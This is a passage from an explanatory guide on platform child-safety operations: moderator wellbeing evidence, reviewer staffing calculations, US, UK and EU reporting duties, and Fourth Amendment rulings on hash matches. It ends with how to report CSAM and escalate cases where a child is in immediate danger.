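Interviews give a better idea of what reviewing CSAM in particular is like. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), 11 moderators who saw CSAM at work described anger, anxiety and intrusive thoughts about it. Spence, Harrison and colleagues found in *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* that moderators relied heavily on support from coworkers. Reviewers who work alone at home or can't discuss cases with anyone may find the same images harder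 to deal with.

The largest of these studies, *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 500 US police investigators, forensic examiners and others in criminal justice. It found no clear link between their mental health and how long, how often or how much CSAM they had viewed, except that violent material was associated with slightly more post-traumatic stress. People did better if they took breaks, talked to colleagues on the case, had control over their work and learned how cases ended.

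This doesn't necessarily contradict the moderator survey. Investigators who couldn't cope may have moved to other work, leaving the more resilient ones to answer. Investigators also see more of a case than a platform's reviewer does. Of those surveyed, 30% always heard how a case ended, while a reviewer may never learn whether a report helped a child. Still, the results suggest that a company shouldn't rely on an exposure limit alone. Both surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether breaks and control improved people's health or whether healthier people were more able to take breaks and felt more in control.

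Several of these measures are easy enough to adopt without stronger proof. A company can pass on any news it gets from NCMEC or the police, let reviewers switch to other work for an afternoon, and schedule time for them to talk to each other. Counselling needs to be confidential, and reviewers need to be able to see that it is. In the moderator survey, people who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress, and those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed.

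Putting all child-safety cases in a specialist team protects other moderators and allows better training, but it exposes the specialists to CSAM more often. If 100 moderators share the cases, each may see CSAM once a week, whereas 10 specialists may each see it every day. The moderator survey suggests that daily exposure is worse, but US law favours the smaller group. Specialists should therefore be volunteers who can leave the team without losing pay.

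### Blurring, greyscale, muted sound and exposure limits

Coop can blur images, display them in greyscale and mute videos by default. Reviewers can change these settings, and moving the mouse over a blurred image reveals it. Trials of blur and greyscale give little reason to expect much protection.

In the first of their two experiments, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to view normal, blurred or greyscale images. The images included violence, self-harm and cruelty to animals, but not child abuse. All three groups felt worse afterwards, and neither blur nor greyscale reduced the effect on mood or anxiety. People who saw blurred images had about 1.4 times as many unwanted memories as those who saw normal ones, though that difference could be due to chance. They also reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which may have cancelled any benefit of blurring.

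Letting people choose the image format didn't clearly help either. In the second experiment, 70% of the 365 people given a choice chose normal images. Those who chose blur or greyscale showed no clear difference in negative mood from the others.

Two earlier trials, which Lewitzka and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. In one, volunteers who could adjust the blur with a slider ended in a more positive mood than those who saw normal images, but a fixed blur made no difference. The other studied working moderators, who viewed normal images and then modified ones, for two weeks each. Greyscale improved positive mood among 76 moderators, while blur reduced it among 37, who found it frustrating. Neither changed negative mood. Because everyone started with normal images, the moderators' expectation that the change would help, or other changes at work, may have affected the results.

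The experiments with volunteers lasted only minutes, and hardly any participants were moderators, so the results do not rule out a benefit for someone who sees these images every day. But a company shouldn't use blurring as a reason to lengthen shifts.

None of these findings shows how modified images affect accuracy. Moderators have complained that the tools make accurate work harder. Lewitzka and colleagues chose a level of blur that still let test viewers tell what the images showed, and they excluded people who made too many mistakes, so their experiments could not show whether the moderators are right. Blurring a face would probably make it harder to judge a teenager's age. Reviewers can start with a blurred image while they read the messages, but they should see a clear one before deciding that a person is an adult.

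None of the trials tested muting. In Mitchell and colleagues' survey, investigators who often viewed CSAM with sound did not have worse mental health than those who seldom did. Muting is still a reasonable default, because a reviewer can turn the sound on if the images aren't enough to decide the case. But a reviewer who clears a video without sound may miss a spoken threat or a remark about a child's age.

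No trial has directly tested exposure limits either. The moderator survey supports reducing daily exposure, while the investigator survey suggests that the amount of exposure matters less than other conditions. A daily limit is a sensible precaution, but nobody knows whether a two-hour limit is much safer than a four-hour one.

### Calculating the number of reviewers

A company can estimate how many reviewers it needs each day with

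reviewers on duty = flags × share reviewed × minutes per item × (1 + double-review share) ÷ daily viewing limit in minutes

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 flags a day. It handles 70% automatically because they are reliable matches to known images, and sends the other 3,000 to reviewers. Each review takes two minutes, and 20% of the cases get a second review, which makes 7,200 minutes of viewing a day. If each person can view material for at most four hours a day, the platform needs 30 reviewers on duty.

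A company that needs 30 reviewers on duty each day has to employ 42 if the queue runs seven days a week and each person works five. If 15% of them are on leave, ill or in training at any time, it needs about 50. That covers only average days, so the company should have spare capacity if a sudden rise in flags would delay urgent cases.

Suppose the 3,000 flags score above 0.80 and have the same mix as those in the invented sampling week used earlier. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would remove about 2,140 flags a day, 20% of which show real abuse.

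| Change | Reviewers on duty | Effect on the cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – |
| Raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 | 9 | Misses about 430 more abusive images a day |
| Cut double review from 20% to 10% | 28 | Fewer mistakes corrected |
| Cut time per item from 2 minutes to 1.5 | 23 | More hurried decisions |
| Cut the viewing limit from 4 hours to 2 | 60 | Same cases, with half the exposure per person |

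The higher threshold requires 21 fewer reviewers a day, but it misses 44% of the abusive images the software had been finding, or about 20 images for each reviewer cut. If the company can't afford 30 reviewers, it could still review lower-scoring flags on accounts that show other warning signs, such as complaints from teenagers. It would miss some abuse, but probably much less than if it ignored all those flags.

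A reviewer who spends four hours a day viewing material, at two minutes per item, can review 120 items. Lewitzka and colleagues cite an estimate that general moderators assess roughly 700 to 2,000 items a day. A company that plans its child-safety team from general moderation figures would therefore hire far too few people.

### Replacing reviewers with AI

Some companies are replacing moderators with software. In August 2025, TikTok told several hundred trust and safety staff in the UK that their jobs were at risk. It planned to move some of the work to other European offices and outside companies, and to rely more on AI. TikTok said automation already removed about 85% of the content taken down for breaking its rules, and that this spared people from watching distressing videos. The Communication Workers Union argued that the AI wasn't ready to replace experienced moderators and that the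 cuts would put users at risk. It also objected that the announcement came as staff were about to vote on union recognition.

The cuts concerned moderation in general, not just child safety. TikTok has a good point about exposure, at least for exact copies of known abuse images. But the 85% figure doesn't resolve the union's objection, because it measures how much of the removed content the software handled, not how often the software was right or what it missed.

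ROOST expects AI to transform moderation. It plans to add more AI features to its tools while keeping versions for organisations that prefer to do without them.

A company that automates the easy items also needs to change how it plans the remaining work. Suppose reviewers handle 3,000 items a day, of which 2,000 are easy and take one minute each, and 1,000 are hard and take four. If software takes over all the easy items, the number of items falls by two-thirds, but the work falls by only a third, from 6,000 minutes to 4,000. If the company then cuts two-thirds of the reviewers, the rest will have only two minutes for each item that needs four.

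## Reporting to the authorities

US law specifies when a company must make a report, but the company decides whether anyone looks at the file first and what the report contains. Letting software send reports without this review may slow the police down, because US courts disagree about whether officers need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has opened.

### The US duty to report

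Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires a provider to report to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has actual knowledge of facts that make one of a list of crimes apparent. Until 2024 the list covered only crimes involving CSAM. The REPORT Act, which became law in May of that year, added child sex trafficking and enticement (persuading a child into sexual activity).

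An adult who asks a 14-year-old online to meet him for sex has probably committed enticement, so the company has to report him. If he has only sent friendly messages and asked her to keep them secret, a reviewer may suspect grooming without being able to identify a crime. The law allows a company to report signs that a listed crime is planned or imminent, but does not require it to.

A company's duty to report depends on what it knows. A company that never scans and whose users never complain can go years without having to report anything. Once a moderator opens a picture and sees apparent CSAM, the company must report it.

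The law leaves scanning voluntary for a constitutional reason. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, but a company can count as the government's agent. Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?* explains that this depends on how much the government participates in what the company does. If Congress ordered every company to scan, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf and needed warrants.

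A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined. The REPORT Act raised the maximum fines and made them depend on the company's size.

| | At least 100 million monthly users | Fewer users | Before the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | $850,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Later failures | $1,000,000 | $850,000 | $300,000 |

The fines apply only to companies that knowingly fail to report, and a reviewer who honestly mistakes a 17-year-old girl for a 20-year-old woman has not done so. The fines therefore give companies less reason to report every doubtful picture than a cautious lawyer might think.

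Companies still face more legal risk from failing to report than from reporting too much. Section 2258B protects them from most lawsuits and criminal charges over the reports they make and the evidence they keep. The protection does not cover intentional misconduct, actual malice, reckless disregard of a substantial risk of physical injury, or acts unrelated to the reporting duty. A company that reports a user wrongly but in good faith will usually not have to compensate the user or pay for the wasted police time.

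The REPORT Act also requires companies to keep the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days. That helps police who reach a case months after the company reported it. But the law leaves the choice of what to include in a report almost entirely to the company. It suggests, but does not require, including the user's identity, location, files and messages.

### The UK duty

The UK's Online Safety Act similarly requires companies that run user-to-user services to have systems for reporting to the National Crime Agency any child sexual exploitation and abuse content they detect. UK companies must report all such content, while foreign companies must report only content linked to the UK, for example because the suspect or the child is there.

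The Act does not require companies to report content in the UK that they already report under another country's arrangements, so an American service that sends everything to NCMEC should have little extra to do.

The UK Act, unlike section 2258A, makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly supply false information in one of these reports. A company that described thousands of unchecked near matches as confirmed CSAM would risk committing this offence.

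The Act leaves it to regulations to set when the duty starts and what a report must contain. A company has to check those regulations to find out whether the duty already applies to it.

### Lawshe v. Verizon

The Florida lawsuit over "apparent" and "unconfirmed" hashes tests how far the American immunity goes. William Lawshe kept pictures in Verizon's cloud storage. Software matched some of them to hashes of suspected CSAM, and reports went to NCMEC automatically. Lawshe says the pictures were lawful, and he sued Verizon and the vendor that ran the storage service.

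In 2025 the judge let the case go ahead. In his view, an "unconfirmed" match called for investigation before a report. The immunity covers companies that are carrying out their reporting duty, so if an "unconfirmed" match does not create that duty, a company that reports one automatically may lose its immunity.

Although the court has since withdrawn the order, its reasoning gives companies a legal motive to review "unconfirmed" matches before reporting them. It would be hard to call a company reckless if a trained reviewer had looked at the picture and recorded why it seemed to show a child.

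### What the police may open without a warrant

If a private person searches something and hands it to the police, officers may repeat the search without a warrant as long as they go no further. Lawyers call this the private-search doctrine, and its leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found a tube containing bags of white powder, and called a federal drug agent. The Supreme Court held that the agent could look too, because it was virtually certain that he would find nothing significant beyond what the employees had already found.

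In an earlier case, *Walter v. United States*, people who received a package of films by mistake opened it and read the explicit descriptions on the boxes, but did not watch the films. Government agents then watched them without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed one.

Police generally don't need a warrant to view a file that a company's reviewer has already opened. In *State v. Rauch Sharak*, a Wisconsin case, a Google employee viewed the flagged pictures before an officer did, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026). Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant when only software has matched the file. Newsom's opinion in *United States v. Brillhart* lists the federal appeals courts on each side.

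| Appeals court | States include | Case | Does a hash match let police open the file without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Texas | Reddick (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | Ohio, Michigan | Miller (2020) | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit | Florida, Georgia | Brillhart (July 2026) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | California, Washington | Wilson (2021) | No |
| Second Circuit | New York | Maher (2024) | No |
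| Fourth Circuit | Virginia, Maryland | Lowers (March 2026) | No |

The same report can therefore have different legal effects in Miami and New York. A company often cannot predict which rule will apply because it may not know where the user lives.

NCMEC faces the same question, although it is a non-profit. In the Tenth Circuit's 2016 *Ackerman* decision, Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, treated it as part of the government for this purpose. AOL's software had flagged one of an email's four attachments as a match, and NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. Gorsuch concluded that opening them all risked exposing private, lawful material that AOL had not examined.

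### Brillhart and Lowers

The two 2026 decisions set out each side most fully. *Brillhart* concerned a file that Google's software had matched to one an employee had already judged to be CSAM. A Florida police officer opened it without a warrant, along with the files that Google's reviewers had confirmed. Federal agents then used what she had seen to obtain warrants for Brillhart's home, car and accounts.

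In *United States v. Lowers*, police in Virginia opened files that Google's software had matched in a private Google Drive account. The Fourth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant. Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026) reported that the judges compared files in cloud storage with papers in a filing cabinet. Users who know that Google might look at their files do not necessarily expect the police to do so.

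The Eleventh Circuit called it a close question whether Brillhart had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his email, and did not decide it. The court held that, either way, the officer had only repeated Google's search. The courts disagree on three points.

Newsom first disagrees with the Fourth Circuit about what a hash is. The court compared it to the description on the film boxes in *Walter*, which gave some information about the films without showing them. Newsom replies that a person writes a description like that, whereas a computer calculates a hash from the same ones and zeros that make up the picture. In his view, a hash "is the content" of a file, not a description of it.

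That claim is overstated, since nobody can turn a hash back into the picture, but his argument does not depend on it. The match shows that the file is identical to one an employee has already seen, which a label on a box cannot show.

The courts also disagree about how much the company has to know. The Fourth Circuit held that a match does not describe what is in the picture. The Ninth Circuit had made a similar point in *Wilson*, where officers learned details about the child and the acts that were not in the company's report. Newsom answers that a private search does not have to be as thorough as the police search that follows. He considers it enough that Google's report gave the category its employee had assigned to the file. He argues that police may look more closely at the same file but go too far when they open additional ones.

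The final disagreement is about whether it matters that Google's employee had looked at a copy in another user's account. Fourth Amendment rights belong to individuals, so the Fourth Circuit concluded that viewing that copy could not remove Lowers's privacy in his own unopened copy. It reasoned that if he could not object to a search of the other user's account, that search should not count against him either. Newsom considers the match itself a sufficient link to the suspect, because it shows that the same file is in the suspect's own account.

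Newsom has the better argument about what an officer is likely to discover by opening an exact match. But a matched file can be lawful if Google's employee misjudged the original. At Google's 2024 error rate of 0.54% for hash matches, an officer would open a private file that was not CSAM in about 1 in 185 unreviewed reports. No court has said whether the corresponding accuracy rate of 99.46% amounts to "virtual certainty".

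The courts also had different evidence. In Brillhart's case, an investigator and a Google employee testified about how hashing works, and nobody contradicted them. Newsom notes that the Fourth Circuit had no such evidence in *Lowers*. Prosecutors who explain the technology properly might persuade some judges, but they would still have to answer the argument about whose file the employee saw.

### Exact matches, near matches and Gasper

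*Brillhart* is a narrow precedent on hash matching. It concerned an exact match to a file that a person at the same company had already judged. Newsom expressly leaves open whether a search with no human involvement would qualify.

The opinion slightly blurs the difference between exact and near matching, and the figures it gives for the reliability of hashing cannot all describe the same technology. It cites a Tenth Circuit case that credited an error rate of one in 50 billion, which is also the estimate for PhotoDNA's near matching. Its other figures range from a 99.99% probability that two matching files are identical to a one in nine quintillion chance of a false match.

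In *State v. Gasper*, decided in January 2026, the Wisconsin Supreme Court went further than the Eleventh Circuit. Snapchat used PhotoDNA to flag a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account, and nobody at the company watched it. NCMEC did not watch it either, but matched it to "visually similar files" that its staff had categorised, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). State investigators and a local officer then watched the video without a warrant.

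The trial court excluded the evidence, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed because the match had made the officers virtually certain of what they would see. It also rejected the argument that only a human can conduct a private search, as Police1 explains. Justice Rebecca Frank Dallet agreed that the evidence should be admitted but disagreed with this reasoning. In her view, Snapchat had not learned from the match what happened in the video, Courthouse News reported.

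Dallet's objection is stronger in this case than it would have been in Brillhart's. An exact match guarantees that an officer will see the same file as the earlier reviewer, while a near match only makes that likely. A court that relies on virtual certainty should therefore at least ask how often matches at that distance are wrong.

Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. Wisconsin urged it not to, arguing that the state decision was not final and that the prosecution could continue even without the disputed evidence, according to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026). The Court's docket, *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026), lists the petition for consideration on 28 September. The petition was not among those granted in the Court's *Order List* (2026) of 5 October or its list of 13 October. Even a refusal would not settle the question,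 because the Court can decline a case without agreeing with the decision below. For now, the answer depends on the jurisdiction in which the police open the file.

### When it is worth opening the file

A suspect does not usually go free just because the police lacked a warrant. Lowers stayed in prison because the Fourth Circuit allowed evidence that police found after he had confessed. The Second Circuit also admitted the evidence in *Maher*, because the officers had reasonably believed that they didn't need a warrant, according to The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*. Officers in New York and Virginia will find it harder to make that argument now that the appeals courts there have ruled.

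Police can usually use the match itself to get a warrant when they need one, so an unopened file delays them more often than it makes them lose the case. In a May 2026 decision quoted by Devin's Digest (2026), a federal appeals court upheld a warrant based partly on hash matches, although officers had not viewed any of the suspect's files. The court reasoned that making officers view the files first would demand certainty, when the law requires only a fair probability.

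That delay can still be much longer than a review would have taken. Suppose a company sends 10,000 automatic reports of exact matches, and 9% of them, or 900, concern users in the United States, the same share as in the CyberTipline's 2025 total. Police pursue 90 of the 900, and half of those are in places that require a warrant. If each of the 45 warrant applications takes two hours, police spend 90 hours on them. A reviewer could have opened all 900 files in seven and a half hours.

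For exact matches, a company could send reports about users abroad automatically and open the file first only when the user seems to be in the US. In this invented example, reviewers would see 900 images instead of 10,000. They would only need to confirm that each image matches its category on the list, and they could pass anything that looks wrong to a second reviewer. If police pursued only 1 in 100 of the reports about US users, reviewers' exposure to the images would probably not be worth the time saved.

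The company should decide for itself which files its employees open. If the police or NCMEC asked it to open particular files, a defendant could argue that the employee who did so was working for the government. The Stanford Internet Observatory's 2024 study found that this risk makes NCMEC careful about telling companies what to look for, even when its advice would improve their reports.

A reviewer should also record which files they opened, because opening one file does not allow investigators to view the others without a warrant. In *United States v. Sparks*, an earlier Eleventh Circuit case, a private person had watched one of two videos on a phone. The court held that a federal agent could watch that video without a warrant, but not the other.

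### "Junk" tips from Meta

In February 2026, US child-abuse investigators testified that many of the tips they received from Meta were "junk", meaning reports that took time to read and gave them nothing to investigate.

Meta's explanation is the coding error at NCMEC described earlier, which sent informational reports to police task forces. Meta found the error only in January, so the investigators may have been describing reports that arrived before the fix.

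The error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By Meta's own account, the task forces still received about 55% as many non-CSAM reports after the fix as before it. NCMEC had also complained about false positives from Meta's age classifier, which a change in routing would not correct.

These figures don't show how many of Meta's tips are worthless. A tip without CSAM can be the most urgent one a task force receives that week, for example if an adult is arranging to meet a child. To estimate how many are worthless, a few task forces could take a random sample of 400 tips from Meta and record whether each described a crime, whether it identified anyone, and whether it was wrong. Comparing tips from before and after the fix would show how much of the problem Meta has solved.

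The REPORT Act may have contributed to the surge in reports. It required companies to report enticement just as their software was getting better at flagging suspicious conversations, and it is much harder to tell from a chat than from a picture whether a crime has taken place. Because companies can be fined for failing to report, they will tend to report when they are unsure.

### Why weak reports reach the police

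Other companies besides Meta also send poor reports, and wrong flags are only part of the cause. The Stanford study found that police have more reports than they can investigate and struggle to tell which ones matter. Many companies leave useful fields on the reporting form blank, sometimes because they have not assigned engineers to automate this. Some do not say whether anyone viewed the file, so officers have to assume nobody did. The study's evidence comes from interviews, which can show how reports go wrong but not what share of them do.

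Missing locations are the most obvious problem with these reports. NCMEC could not determine a location for about 3 million of its 2025 reports, and it publishes a list of companies whose reports lacked the information it needed. Amazon's retracted reports alone could account for more than a third of the 3 million. The list is useful, but a company can improve its position by adding locations to reports about harmless pictures. Including each company's error rate would make the list more informative.

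Public pressure has produced some improvements that the law does not require. Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to technology companies about NCMEC's complaints and published what he learned. Amazon and Meta both told him about the changes described earlier, but neither gave an error rate that would let anyone check its progress. Letters are a poor substitute for a standard, because a senator can write to only a few companies and may stop at any time.

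### Too many reports or too few

Weak reports do the most harm when the police can't tell them from strong ones. Suppose a police unit can investigate 100 reports a month, and a company sends it 100, of which 5 would lead to a child who is being abused. The unit finds all 5 children. The company then lowers its threshold for reporting and sends 900 more reports, of which 1 would lead to another abused child. If the unit has to pick 100 of the 1,000 reports at random, it will find fewer than 1 of the 6 children on average.

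Making the strong reports easy to find matters more than cutting the number of reports. Defenders of broad reporting would rightly say that the sixth child had no chance before. The company can keep that chance, without losing the other five children among weaker reports, by marking the 900 reports as low-confidence. The unit can then still investigate the first 100, and turn to the others when it has time or when a second report names the same person.

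Labels do not remove the harm to users. Most of the 900 reports will name people who have done nothing wrong, and the police may keep those names for years. If a flag is probably wrong and describes no urgent danger, the company should first have someone read the surrounding messages. It should send a report if the reviewer finds reason to suspect a crime, not merely because a score passed the threshold.

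A company should also recheck a sample of cleared flags to find cases it should have reported. If 6 of 300 sampled flags turn out to be real cases, and the company clears 20,000 flags a year, it is probably failing to report about 400 cases a year. Police won't complain about reports they never receive, so a company that relies only on complaints will keep cutting its reporting too far.

### What to put in a report

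The officer who reads a report can't see the company's systems and may never have used its service. The table shows how the same facts can be useless or helpful.

| Part of the report | Not much use | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened the files | Left blank | A reviewer opened files 1 and 2. Nobody opened file 3. |
| How the company found them | "Detected by our systems" | File 3 is an exact match to an entry on NCMEC's list |
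| Confidence | "Score: 0.97" | Reviewers confirmed 55% of recent flags with this score |
| Context | The flagged message alone | The messages around it and both users' stated ages |
| Location | The country on the user's profile | The IP address of the upload, with the exact time and time zone |
| Urgency | "High priority" on every report | The adult proposes to meet the child on Saturday |

The entry about who opened the files has to be accurate for each one. An officer in Florida may be able to open file 3 without a warrant, while an officer in Virginia should get one first. If the company wrongly says that someone opened it, the officer in Virginia may unknowingly carry out an unlawful search. A reviewer who saw only a blurred thumbnail should say so.

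The report should give the list, the type of match and any tag such as "apparent". For a near match, it should also give how often the company's checks have found matches at that distance to be wrong. Police can then include this information in a warrant application, and the judge can decide how much weight it deserves.

The report should have separate entries for confidence about the picture and confidence about the person's age. It should give the source of any age estimate, because an officer will treat a birth date on a school document very differently from a classifier's estimate. It should also include any evidence that favours the user.

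An IP address is much less useful without an exact time, because internet providers reassign addresses. The report should state the time zone, since a mistake of a few hours could send police to the wrong home. Mobile networks often put many customers behind the same address, so the report should also include the port number, which helps the provider tell those customers apart. If the company knows several recent addresses, it should say which one the user had at the time of the upload.

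A company should mark a report as urgent only if it can say why in one sentence. When a child may be in immediate danger, it should also contact the police directly.

Some reports will still be wrong, and the company needs a way to withdraw them. Suppose it discovers in June that someone added a lawful picture to its hash list in March, and the picture has since triggered 200 reports. The company should remove the entry, send NCMEC the 200 report numbers with a short explanation, and ask NCMEC to pass the correction to every agency that received one of the reports. It should start with reports that name a user, because police may be about to act on them. If a report also contains files that are CSAM, the company should withdraw only the part about the lawful picture.

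A company that has mistakenly reported a lawful picture should state plainly in its correction that the picture was lawful. An officer who reads only "We are updating this report" could think the suspicion still stands. The company should also keep the picture and its record of the mistake, because a user the police have already questioned may need both to clear their name.

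## Escalating when a child may be in immediate danger

A case is urgent when a child could come to serious harm before the ordinary review queue reaches it. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent in 2025, about 145 a day. It identified them through notifications from companies, internal alerts, and its staff's reading of chats and files. NCMEC does not say how many came from each source, so the total does not show how well companies recognise emergencies.

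### Signs of an urgent case

Reviewers need signs they can point to in a chat or file, because people differ in what alarms them.

| Sign | Urgent | Can usually wait for ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing abuse | A live video, a newly made image, or a child who writes that someone at home is abusing them | An image that has circulated for years |
| Planned meeting | The messages mention a day, a place or travel | A vague wish to meet one day |
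| Active sextortion | Someone is threatening the child and demanding money or images now | The child says the contact ended months ago |
| Suicide threat | The child says they intend to die, above all if they mention a time or method | A quoted song lyric |

Details of time and place matter because few conversations lead to a meeting. NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025. In just over 800 of them, or about 1 in 1,700, an offender had travelled to meet a child, although NCMEC may not have learned of every journey.

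Financial sextortion is far more common. Reports averaged 137 a day in 2025, 37% more than the year before. The offender often uses a fake account to persuade a teenage boy to send a sexual image, then immediately demands money. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who killed themselves after this happened to them. A platform should therefore treat a live demand for money as urgent even if the boy has not mentioned suicide.

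### When too many reports are marked urgent

A company can ask for high priority and give its reason when it files a CyberTipline report. NCMEC can also raise a report's priority, and its case-management software helps it alert police to the most urgent reports.

The urgent mark loses its value if companies use it too freely. Suppose a police unit can handle 16 urgent reports a day. If 10 arrive each day, officers can review them all that day. If 40 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 24 a day, and after a week a new report waits more than ten days behind 168 others. Officers would then have to sort the urgent reports again, using whatever the companies wrote in them.

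NCMEC (2026) counted more than 50,000 financial sextortion reports in 2025. If few of those were among the 53,000 reports it escalated, escalating every one would nearly double the urgent caseload. Police capacity is already short in places. In June 2026, four agents at the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation were trying to identify and locate more than 150 child victims of sextortion (TBI, 2026).

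A company can check its use of the mark by having a senior investigator reread 50 marked reports and 50 unmarked enticement reports each month. If 30 of the marked reports met none of the written criteria, reviewers need clearer instructions. If 5 of the unmarked reports included a date for a meeting, the company is missing emergencies.

### Steps and time limits

US and EU law set no deadlines in minutes for these cases, so a company has to choose its own. The following targets would suit a large service.

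| Step | Person responsible | Time after the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Save the evidence and stop contact with the child | First reviewer, or software | 5 minutes |
| Read the case | Reviewer on the urgent queue | 15 minutes |
| Decide whom to tell | Duty lead | 30 minutes |
| Phone the police, send the data and file the CyberTipline report | Duty lead | 45 minutes |
| Confirm that a named officer has the case | Duty lead | 2 hours |
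| Look for new messages and other victims, and send what turns up | Investigator | 24 hours |

The platform should save the evidence first because either user may delete messages once contact stops. It can hold the adult's messages without closing his account, since closing it might alert him before the police are ready. In a sextortion case, the offender may respond by publishing the image, so the platform should also block copies on its own service and show the child how to use Take It Down.

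The duty lead is a named person who can approve a disclosure without asking anyone else. A week has 168 hours, so covering the role at all times takes about five full-time staff, allowing for leave and illness. A small company could instead have someone on call at home. Roblox (2025) describes round-the-clock teams and direct channels to the FBI and NCMEC for serious threats. A company can test its arrangements by ringing the duty number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long it takes someone to answer.

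### Emergency disclosure in US and EU law

Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code generally forbids companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing their contents. It makes exceptions for CyberTipline reports and for emergencies. A company may give messages and account records to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The police need no warrant, and a disclosure made in good faith is not unlawful merely because the alarm turns out to be false.

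A planned meeting at which an adult intends to abuse a child should normally qualify for the emergency exception. It is less clear whether the exception applies when someone demands money from a boy who shows no sign of suicidal thoughts, but the company can send that case to NCMEC without relying on the exception.

Under the emergency exception, a platform may disclose data but does not have to, even if the police ask. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests from authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

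The exception for message contents covers disclosure to government bodies, which the statute defines as American ones, so a US company may need to report a foreign emergency through the FBI or NCMEC. It does not cover disclosure to parents or private helplines. A company can usually tell a parent that it is worried about a child's safety, but it should take legal advice before quoting or describing the messages.

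Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store content for their users. If a service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has.

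The country concerned can be where the crime takes place or where the suspect or victim is. If a man in Lyon is arranging to meet a girl in Turin, both France and Italy qualify. A company that can't tell which country is involved must inform the authorities in the country where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, or both.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

A platform needs little evidence to hold an adult's messages, hide a child's profile from that adult or show the child a helpline number, because it can reverse these steps. A person needs to judge whether to request a police visit or call a parent, but does not need to be certain that the child is in danger.

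Any reviewer should be able to take a case directly to the duty lead, and to call the police if the child might be harmed before the lead answers. Coop already allows part of this by letting moderators with access to child-safety cases send any case they are reviewing to the child-safety queue, according to ROOST. Only the duty lead should be able to downgrade an urgent case.

The reviewer should write a short note at the time, such as "Girl says she is 13. Man's age unknown. Meeting at 8 p.m. Nobody has checked whether they are related." The duty lead then adds the decision, the reason, and who received which data. Recording what was unknown is useful because a decision can look careless once people know how the case ended.

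### A timed example

Suppose a man writes to a 13-year-old girl, "See you at the station at 8. Don't tell your mum." He may be a stranger who intends to abuse her, or an uncle planning a surprise birthday present.

- **18:10.** The software flags the chat. The platform saves it and holds the man's messages.
- **18:20.** A reviewer reads the last 50 messages, finds no mention of family, and estimates a 30% chance that the girl is in danger.
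- **18:25.** The duty lead has to decide whether to call the police now or give a grooming specialist 20 minutes to look at the case.

An unneeded visit could lead officers to question an innocent man in front of his niece. Suppose that does 5,000 units of harm, the figure used earlier for a wrong police report, and failing to protect a child in danger does 100,000. Then a call is justified whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. At 30%, the lead should clearly call unless the specialist can improve the decision.

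Suppose the specialist would recognise 80% of false alarms but wrongly dismiss 3% of real cases. The chance that officers arrive too late is 5% if the lead calls now and 10% if the lead waits. The expected harm is then:

| Source of harm | Call at 18:25 | Ask the specialist first |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded visit | 3,500 | 700 |
| Specialist dismisses a real case | 0 | 900 |
| Police arrive too late | 1,500 | 2,910 |
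| Total | 5,000 | 4,510 |

Asking the specialist is slightly better. At 18:45 she reports that the man has sent nearly the same message to two other girls that month. The lead phones the police, and officers are at the station by 19:20. If the specialist had found messages about the mother's birthday cake, the platform would have released the man's messages and recorded the flag as a false alarm.

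The answer changes if the lead faces the same decision at 19:15. Suppose the chance that officers arrive too late is then 15% if the lead calls immediately and 40% if the lead waits another 20 minutes. The expected harm is 8,000 units for calling now and 13,240 for waiting, so the lead should call at once. The specialist can review the chat while officers travel and tell them what she finds.

These results depend heavily on the estimates. A company won't have time to do these calculations during an emergency, but it can work through cases like this beforehand and give duty leads a simple rule, such as never waiting for a second opinion when the meeting is less than an hour away.

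### Police, NCMEC, a parent or a helpline

| Contact | What they can do | Main drawback | Contact first when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Send an officer to the child | A visit can't be undone, and the company has to find the right force | Harm may happen within hours |
| NCMEC | Work out a location and alert the right agency | Adds a step before police act | The location is unclear |
| Parent | Stay with the child and get help | May be the abuser, or may punish the child | A child is suicidal or being extorted and nothing suggests danger at home |
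| Helpline | Let the child talk to someone outside the family | Often can't send anyone, and the child has to make contact | The child needs support but is not in danger today |

A company will often need more than one of these. In the station example, it should phone the police first, then file the CyberTipline report and include the officer's name so that two agencies do not start separate searches.

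Outside the United States, the company should find the right contacts before it needs them. Tech Coalition's *Developer Good Practices* points companies to INHOPE, an international network of hotlines. Some of its members accept reports directly from companies, while others only direct them to the police.

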